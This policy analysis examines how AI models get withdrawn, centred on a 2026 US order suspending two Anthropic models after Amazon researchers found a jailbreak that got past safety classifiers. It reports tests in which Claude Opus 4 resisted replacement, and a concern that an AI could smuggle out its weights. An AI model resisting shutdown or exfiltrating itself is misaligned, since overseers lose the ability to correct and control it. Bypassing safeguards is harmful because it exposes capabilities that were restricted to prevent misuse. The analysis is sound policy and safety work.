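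Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same issue. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Programmers must find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that refuses such questions is less useful to them.

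The government based its case on what else the model could do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Fable 5 had Mythos's abilities too, but safeguards restricted their use. On this view, a bypass that yields a few minor flaws suggests that somebody may soon find a more effective bypass.

Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle that point, since it covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company replies instead that it sets its safety classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a margin around the dangerous ones. A weak jailbreak may unlock only requests in that margin, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique was of this kind. Anthropic's testers had also spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.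 But the company wrote on June 12 that someone would probably find one eventually.

There is therefore strong evidence that the recall did little about the known technique, but much weaker evidence on whether it prevented something worse, because that depends on jailbreaks nobody had found. A regulator that waits for proof of such a jailbreak may act too late, but without that requirement it can justify suspending almost any powerful model.

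### Eighteen days of repairs

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Both models were still offline on Thursday, June 18. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already resolved the problem, but that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic made more changes, which agency heads gradually approved.

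Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government could see exactly who would be using the model. The public had to wait until the controls ended on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, with the cloud partners to follow.

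Switching the models off had taken hours, but restoring them took almost three weeks. Some of that time was spent on engineering and some on negotiation, but it isn't clear from the published accounts how much each took.

The main fix was the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic expects the model to give too little detail to help an attacker. When a request triggers the classifier, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is slightly odd, because Opus 4.8 was among the models that could reproduce the behaviour in the report.

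The repair causes more false alarms for honest users. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase but said it would keep refining the system to reduce them. If the technique really exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work, programmers are putting up with these false alarms for very little extra safety. The better argument for the classifier is that it keeps people further from abilities that other models lack.

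Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's results, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. A scale like this could have given both sides a common basis for argument on June 12, when they had only hours.

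### A withdrawal that left copies behind

Google's withdrawal of Gemma shows that a developer has much less power to recall a model once it has published the weights. Gemma is a family of open-weight models that Google also offered through AI Studio, a website for software developers. In autumn 2025, Gemma produced false allegations of sexual misconduct against US senator Marsha Blackburn, who demanded that Google answer for them. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio (OECD, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator*, 2025).

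Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended, according to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*. Removing the model from a website was a reasonable response, since casual users are the most likely to stop using it when it leaves the website, but this did not correct the model. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still use Gemma through the API, and people who had downloaded it could keep running it.

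On November 21, Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive again and accused the company of failing to respond meaningfully (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire*, 2025).

### The cases compared

The table leaves out models that never reached the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided not to release it.

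| Case | Who decided | Speed | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI, amid complaints | About 5 days from release to rollback | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | Earlier version restored |
| Grok's discarded instructions, July 2025 | xAI | 16 hours from update to shutdown | Grok's replies on X | Old code deleted |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | OpenAI | No notice | ChatGPT only | Return promised in about a day, for paying users |
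| Gemma, autumn 2025 | Google, after a senator's complaint | Unclear | AI Studio only | API and downloaded copies remained |
| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days' notice | ChatGPT, with a later date for some business uses | Gone from the app, still in the API |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Under 5 hours from the written order | All users of both models | Back by July 1, with a new classifier |

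No developer in these cases decided on its own to withdraw a successful model from everyone because people might misuse it. OpenAI and xAI each acted on their own initiative, but in response to defects that had embarrassed them in public. A government imposed the only complete withdrawal over misuse, against the developer's wishes.

The list also over-represents faults that are easy to see. Flattery and abuse are obvious to anyone who reads the answers, and people post them online. If an update made a model slightly worse at spotting dangerous combinations of medicines, each user would see only a plausible answer, and the fault might last until the developer replaced the model for some other reason. The records would then show an ordinary retirement, or nothing. Nobody can work out from the listed cases what share of faults developers catch.

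Corrections that a developer makes without announcing them are also missing from the published cases, so recalls could be much more common than those cases suggest, and many could be faster.

The companies' accounts also do not include the number of people harmed before a recall or protected by it. OpenAI gave the number of people using ChatGPT in April 2025, but not how many acted on the flattering model's advice. The comparison of Fable 5 with other models suggests that the suspension prevented little harm from Amazon's technique. There is no similar test for attacks people might have attempted with the model during the 19 days it was unavailable.

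## Laws under which a government can order a withdrawal

The US government cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to Fable 5 by writing to Anthropic. This worked because Anthropic had custody of the model. If the weights had been on thousands of private machines, officials would have had to find every owner, many of them in other countries. The European Union already has a law for ordering such a withdrawal, but the United States had none in June 2026, so officials used export controls.

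### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information American firms need a licence to export. Most of its rules are public and apply to everyone. It can also send an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors to specific customers in China, and public restrictions often follow.

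The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. It did not order a general shutdown, but such a requirement works as a ban until Commerce grants a licence.

Bloomberg published Commerce's letter on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two provisions that the letter cites. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's analysis, written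 before the letter became public, had guessed that Commerce relied instead on its powers over weapons of mass destruction.

The second provision is a poor basis for the letter because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern.

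### Exports that never leave the country

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, US rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. For example, a company that shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from India in its Texas office has legally exported them to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

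This rule is very hard to follow for a chatbot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a deemed export could occur when a customer's foreign employee uses a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent that calls it. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know the nationality of people using other companies' software as well as its own account holders, which made it likely that an order aimed at foreigners would lead it to withdraw the models for everyone.

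Answering a prompt probably does not "release" any technology, because the user receives text and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

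Commerce could answer that a user can extract much of a model from its outputs by distillation. The Harvard essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code to run. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should matter more for a chatbot.

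The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might instead count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user receives the answer. But the letter named the models and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

The challengers seem to have the stronger argument, particularly about foreigners inside the United States. One challenger, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so the court may have little left to decide.

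The doubtful legal basis did not slow the recall. Anthropic complied within hours, far less time than a court case takes. Because one company controls access to a hosted model, the model is easy to withdraw for good reasons, but also on a weak legal theory if that company decides not to resist.

### Objections to government by letter

On June 18, House members from both parties demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justify the directive's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

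Commerce also used letters to ease and then end the restriction. The June 26 letter let Mythos 5 return and exempted its approved users' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The June 30 letter, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, ended the licence requirement for both models. Other developers had no published standard for predicting what would lead to a similar letter. The secrecy also encouraged speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk.

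In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an obvious interest in more procedure, having just lost its main new product. Still, existing law already allows something closer to what it wants. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds for worrying models, so that every developer would know which models were covered.

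### Europe's power to request a recall

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a withdrawal as any measure meant to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines a recall as any measure meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Switching off a hosted model fits the definition of a recall. Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning finished products, but the Act also uses both terms for the general-purpose models inside them.

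National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act, but the European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Under the Commission's official text of *Article 93*, it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its existing obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

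The Commission can ask a provider to reduce risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts for such an evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would also let officials inspect the weights and the hosting infrastructure. The clause on recalls does not mention an evaluation, so on its wording the Commission could request a recall before finishing one, though a provider would surely argue that this was neither necessary nor appropriate.

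The Commission's request is not entirely voluntary, because Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Anthropic's negotiations in Washington followed a similar course without any such rules.

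These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to amend the Act, but according to AI Central (2026) the main change was a delay to its rules on high-risk systems. Developers of standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and makers of regulated products that contain AI have until August 2028. The official text consolidated on July 27 contains no amendment to Article 93.

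A recall under the Act would cover only the EU market, so the developer could keep serving customers elsewhere. A hosted service could comply with this more easily than with the American order, because it is much easier to tell roughly which country a customer is in than to verify their nationality.

### Bills before the US Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most capable models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of them is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure, in which a new regulator inside the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

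The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public rules for emergency withdrawals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the original bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The clauses described here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

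Under that text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, where that help is not publicly available, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The technique that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 exposed only a few software flaws, so officials would have had trouble meeting this test with the technique alone and would have had to base their case on the hacking abilities that the safeguards restrict.

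The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the fault first, but the Secretary could skip this step, with written reasons, if the danger was too imminent. The order would lapse after at most 45 days. Within the first 10 days, the developer could apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

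A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. But until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under these rules it could have started and finished as a provisional order without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Anthropic would still have had reasons, access to the evidence and a deadline, which is more than it got in June.

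The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Because the rule covers only that ground, an administration could say it was acting on a different one, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

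Orders could cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its public release. The June letter restricted Anthropic's foreign employees but did not stop its American staff from running the models. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to 10 years in prison.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

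The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. One sponsor describes its emergency power to halt models as targeted at those that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model without the new system of evaluations to help it decide when to do so.

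### How far an order can reach

The table compares what each law would let a government do about a hosted service, weights on a server in another country, and a model that anyone can download.

| Instrument | Hosted service | Weights held abroad | Open-weight download |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control notice (used in June 2026) | Yes in practice, on a disputed legal basis | Can require a licence to send them, but is hard to enforce against a foreign holder | Probably exempt once the weights are widely available |
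| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Yes, within the EU | Only where a provider offers the model in the EU | Can make the provider stop offering it, but existing copies remain |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Yes, including internal use | Through the developer, if it still controls them | Can stop publication, but existing copies remain |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts (not law) | Yes, above all before release | Through the developer, if it still controls them | Can prevent publication, but existing copies remain |

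Sending unpublished weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary technology export than answering a prompt does, but export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption even for Fable 5, and the claim would be stronger for a file that millions of people had downloaded. A developer that publishes a model's weights may therefore put the model beyond the reach of export law while also giving up its own power to recall it.

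Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension order would also apply to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights, unless the order provided otherwise. This might work against an American company, but a developer in another country could ignore the order, and investigators would first have to prove where the later model's abilities came from.

A government has most of its power over open weights before they are published. This favours approval schemes like the MONITOR Act's over emergency orders, at least for developers within the government's jurisdiction. An American regulator could refuse to let an American company publish a model, but it could not have stopped a Chinese developer from publishing Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that reproduced the behaviour in Amazon's report.

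Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown, Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported. This bill is not law either. Read literally, it would prevent developers of these systems from publishing the weights, because nobody can maintain the ability to shut down copies on other people's machines.

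## Notice periods, pinned versions and promises to keep old weights

A business that has built software on a model needs time to test a replacement before the old one stops working, so developers and cloud companies publish policies on how they withdraw models. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the date when requests to it stop working. The policies show how far a company has limited its freedom to recall a model, because a promise to keep a model running is also, to some degree, a promise not to recall it.

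### The published terms

The table compares the terms published by OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Microsoft sells OpenAI's and other developers' models through its Azure cloud. The AWS terms apply only to models launched on its Bedrock service since September 7, 2026.

| Company | Terms as of | Minimum notice | Minimum life | Stated exception |
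|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nov 18, 2026 | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | Dec 3, 2026 | 60 days | About a year from release, marked tentative | None |
| Google Cloud | May 1, 2026 | No fixed period; the date follows the release of the next stable version | "Not before" dates for some models | None |
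| Microsoft (Azure) | May 18, 2026 | 60 days; 30 for previews | 18 months for most finished models | Compliance or security issues |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Nov 14, 2026 | 6 months for most models; 45 days for others | A date on the model's information card, where one applies | For GPT-6.1 Sol, the same as OpenAI's |

OpenAI can shorten its notice when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement". Neither policy defines the concerns that would justify these exceptions, so each company judges for itself.

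Anthropic's policy has no such exception, but the company still disabled Fable 5 in June without a notice period. Strictly speaking, this broke no promise, because the 60 days apply to retirement and Anthropic had only suspended the model. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 as active, with retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027. Customers can plan around these dates in ordinary times, but the dates give them almost no protection in an emergency, which is good for the developer's ability to recall a model.

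Most of the companies also close a model to new customers before they retire it. Microsoft does this 12 months after launch, and Google Cloud one month before retirement. On Bedrock, new customers cannot adopt a model once its notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. A developer worried about a model could use the same method to keep new customers from adopting it without breaking software that already depends on it.

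### How firmly the companies keep to them

OpenAI's list of shutdowns does not always match its notice policy. On October 14, 2026, the company announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. GPT-5 got the full six months' notice, but these two models got only three, although neither looks like a preview or a specialised variant and OpenAI gave no safety reason for the shorter period.

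OpenAI's notice policy has also changed. In August 2026 it applied three months' notice only to specialised variants of the company's general models. By November OpenAI had added image generators to that group, and on November 10 it gave one of them, gpt-image-2, exactly three months' notice. Older image models had received six months' notice in June.

Google has withdrawn models faster. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave most of its current stable models an earliest shutdown date about a year after release. On August 13, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash through its Gemini API, with an introductory price due to last until the end of the year. On October 8, eight weeks after the release, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in its release notes.

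Google also wrote in September that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain "until further notice". It gave notice for two of them 45 days later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. Google began rerouting their traffic on December 1. On the same day, it gave customers of Gemini 4 Argon, a leading model released in October, two weeks' notice that their requests would go to another model.

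Some changes extend a model's availability. In July 2025 Microsoft typically promised to keep a finished model available for one year, and it has since raised that to 18 months. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of one image model from October 2026 to March 2027.

A published policy is decent evidence of what a company intends, but it only weakly predicts what the company will do under pressure. The company can rewrite the policy, make an exception or miss its own target, so a customer who wants a firmer commitment needs a contract. A government can also override the policy, as the US Commerce Department did in June.

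### One model with several retirement dates

A model may remain available through another host after its developer shuts it down. Microsoft's retirement date for GPT-4.1 on Azure was October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's own shutdown, but its date for the separate version of Azure for US government customers is October 14, 2027. Government offices can therefore keep using the model for nine months after OpenAI withdraws it from its standard API.

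Anthropic's models show the same pattern on Bedrock, where Amazon sets the schedule. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 from its own API on August 5, 2026. In late November, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* still listed the model as deprecated, meaning that it worked but was due to be retired. Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model on November 16, more than five weeks after Google's own Gemini API had stopped serving it.

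Some customers may keep access to a model after its last public date. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS allows for private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets administrators of business and school accounts turn some older ChatGPT models back on for a limited time.

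These later dates matter most when the old model has a fault, because people may keep using it for months after its developer retires it.

### Why a pinned version slows correction

Software can request one fixed version of a model, which engineers call version pinning. The request usually uses a name with a date in it, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a general name like OpenAI's "chat-latest".

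Customers have good reasons to pin a model version. A hospital that has checked a model's summaries against its own records doesn't want the model to change overnight, even for the better. Pinning also protects customers against bad updates, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

Microsoft commits to this stability on Azure. Once a model is generally available, its weights are fixed, and security patches to the surrounding software do not affect its answers. Customers with standard deployments can choose to be upgraded automatically when a new default version appears or only when the old one retires. They can also refuse all automatic upgrades, but then their software stops working on the retirement date. Customers with reserved computing capacity must always switch versions themselves.

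Many faults lie in a model's weights. A developer that retrains the model to remove one normally releases the result as a new version, so customers who have pinned the old version don't receive the fix.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that Claude Opus 4.5 had a dangerous weakness that its successor, Opus 4.6, fixed. Customers who always used the newest model would have had the fix when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. But Anthropic did not deprecate Opus 4.5 until November 23, and requests to it will work until January 22, 2027. A customer who kept using Opus 4.5 until then would have gone without the fix for 351 days.

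If a fifth of use stayed on the old version throughout, the remaining exposure would be 0.2 × 351 days, or about 70 days of use by everyone. The flattering GPT-4o update might have caused roughly as much if OpenAI had left it in place for everyone until the next regular update. The one-fifth is an invented figure. The true exposure would probably be lower, because customers gradually leave an old version.

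Announcing the retirement sooner would have helped only to a limited extent. If 60 days' notice had started the day the fix came out, Opus 4.5 would have run until April 6.

A safety classifier, by contrast, sits outside the model, so Anthropic could have placed the same one in front of both versions. Pinned customers would then have been protected without changing anything. If the classifier had taken 18 days to build, as long as the June suspension of Fable 5 lasted, they would have had it by February 23.

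This only helps with some faults, though. A classifier can block requests for a working cyberattack because they share recognisable features. It would be much harder to build one that catches flattery or slightly bad medical advice, which can turn up in an answer to almost any question. Editing a chat app's system prompt would not help businesses that use the API. Pinning is therefore a bigger obstacle to correcting defects than to stopping misuse, and correcting defects is where custody should have its clearest advantage.

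Google avoided the delay when it rerouted requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to the newer model. All customers moved at once, including those who had asked for 3.7 by name, so an urgent fix in the newer version would have reached them all that day. Google seems to have had more ordinary motives, though. In September it limited access to its Gemini 2.5 models to preserve computing capacity, and it has not cited safety for the later changes.

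When Google was moving customers off Gemini 2.5 Pro, it warned them that the replacement handled some requests differently, which could break their software, and that they would pay the new model's rates. A company that reroutes traffic this freely for its own convenience may also push careful customers towards models they can download, where a fix takes effect only if they install it.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

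Developers normally keep a retired model's weights in storage. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From that date, the promise also covers models with significant internal use.

Storing an old model is cheap, but serving it costs more because it needs chips to hold its weights even when hardly anyone is using it, and engineers have to keep it working as the software around it changes. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

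Anthropic gives four reasons for regretting the retirement of models, including that some users are attached to a particular model and that researchers lose the chance to study it. Another, which Anthropic calls its most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic's other reason for keeping old weights is safety. It tested Claude Opus 4 in fictional situations where the model was about to be taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its survival, especially when its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it no other option, it resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". A model that expects its weights to be kept may have less reason to resist replacement.

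These tests are good evidence that the problem exists, at least in artificial settings designed to leave the model no acceptable way out, but they are not evidence that the promise solves it. Anthropic reported no comparison between models told about the promise and models that weren't. It also says that the problem has to be addressed partly through training. Supporters make a broader argument that later models will learn from training data how the company treated earlier ones, and will be easier to work with if it kept its promise. That is plausible but would be very difficult to test.

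Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to make the interviews standard and to provide more support for users who would miss a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

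Anthropic announced on June 30, 2025, that it would retire Claude Opus 3, and did so on January 5, 2026. The 189 days' notice was more than three times the minimum. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the company's chat app can still choose the model, and software developers can apply for API access. Anthropic says it intends to approve applications liberally.

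Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it and because it was the company's best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024. In its retirement interview, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay before posting it but do not edit it. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

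This kind of access could make some withdrawals easier. Offering it to people attached to GPT-4o might have prevented much of the protest when OpenAI removed the model in August 2025. But the developer has to keep monitoring every model it leaves available, looking for faults and misuse. If a new jailbreak works on several generations of Claude, Anthropic will have to protect Opus 3 as well as its current models.

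### Whether a dangerous model should be deleted

A developer that preserves a model's weights, as promised, can bring the model back later. It therefore has less to lose by withdrawing the model on suspicion, which makes the decision easier. The economists' argument about irreversible choices applies here too, because deletion cannot be undone. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, since investigators could no longer run the model or examine its weights.

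In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom grants that Anthropic has a considerable case for its policy, but he thinks the company should not have promised to keep old weights. He imagines people discovering that a future Claude model, already in use for some time, has extremely dangerous abilities, perhaps in building biological weapons. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly, and keeping its weights might then be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out.

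He also rejects keeping weights as a way to stop models from misbehaving. He thinks a company that has to set its policies to avoid provoking an AI should never have developed and deployed it. This is a fair criticism of the decision to build such a model, but it is little help to a company that already has one. The promise requires very little of Anthropic, and the company has other reasons for making it.

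The argument about theft is harder to answer. Deleting an old model that many others have overtaken would help little, because it is hardly worth stealing. But Haggstrom has in mind a model that can do something no other model can, and the weights of such a model are worth a great deal.

Even then, deletion protects people only if the developer has no other model with the same ability. By November 2026 Anthropic had released two successors to Fable 5. Destroying only Fable 5's weights would have done little to discourage a thief who could try to steal those of Fable 5.2 instead. Deletion makes the most sense together with a decision to stop building models of that kind, which is a much bigger step than a recall.

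One of Haggstrom's readers suggested a compromise in which the developer would move a dangerous model to a secure facility with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and delete it on a set date. Deleting the model would break Anthropic's promise to keep the weights, but the other steps would not, because the promise doesn't require the weights to stay on connected machines.

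The promise to keep old weights is, like the others, a published policy that Anthropic could abandon if the danger were great enough or a government insisted. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. A regulator who wanted proof of deletion would have to send inspectors into the company, and even they could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

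## Contracts for models run by cloud partners or on a customer's premises

Many businesses use Claude or GPT without dealing directly with the developer. They buy access through a cloud company or, less often, run a model on their own premises. The developer may be unable to switch off such a copy itself. If so, its power to recall the model depends on how engineers set up the copy and on what the cloud company or customer has agreed to do.

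### Amazon's copies of Claude

On Bedrock, Amazon runs its own copy of Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot access. Amazon keeps one such account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock operates. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, customers can call Claude from 27 regions, though Amazon processes many of their requests in other regions.

A recall on Bedrock therefore needs Amazon's cooperation, which Anthropic got in June 2026. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves Amazon's notice of the withdrawal, posted at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, about four hours after Anthropic received the government's order. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Amazon restored Fable 5 on July 1, the same day the model returned to Anthropic's own services.

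This was an easy test of the arrangement, because a government order gave both companies a strong reason to act and Amazon had reported the jailbreak. A harder test would come if Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw a popular model over a risk that Amazon considered minor. A great deal would then depend on the contract, which neither company has published.

Amazon's instructions to customers show some of the conditions that Anthropic can set. A customer can request up to 5 million input tokens a minute on Bedrock without Anthropic's further approval, which implies that a larger allowance needs it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic also manages which customers may use Claude without Amazon keeping their data. Since Anthropic negotiated these powers, it probably also negotiated a right to withdraw a model. But that right would only oblige Amazon to act, and if Amazon refused, Anthropic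 would have to go to court.

Amazon can also act without Anthropic. Its abuse policy lets it suspend a customer's access to any model, or to Bedrock as a whole, if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer its questions.

### Who operates Claude on other clouds

Amazon sells Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic operates the models and Amazon handles only logins, access permissions and billing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* says that for customer workspaces created since September 18, 2026, the models run on Amazon's infrastructure. Both services may therefore use Amazon's hardware, but Anthropic can itself stop the models only on the service it operates.

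Google Cloud offers a similar choice between "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed" versions of Claude. In the first, Google runs the models and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

Microsoft sells Claude through its Foundry service, where Anthropic operates every copy. In April 2026 these copies ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, as a customer complained on Microsoft's website (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). Customers can now choose to run some models in Microsoft's data centres, but Microsoft says Anthropic still operates those models.

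| Where customers buy Claude | Who operates the models | How Anthropic can withdraw one |
|---|---|---|
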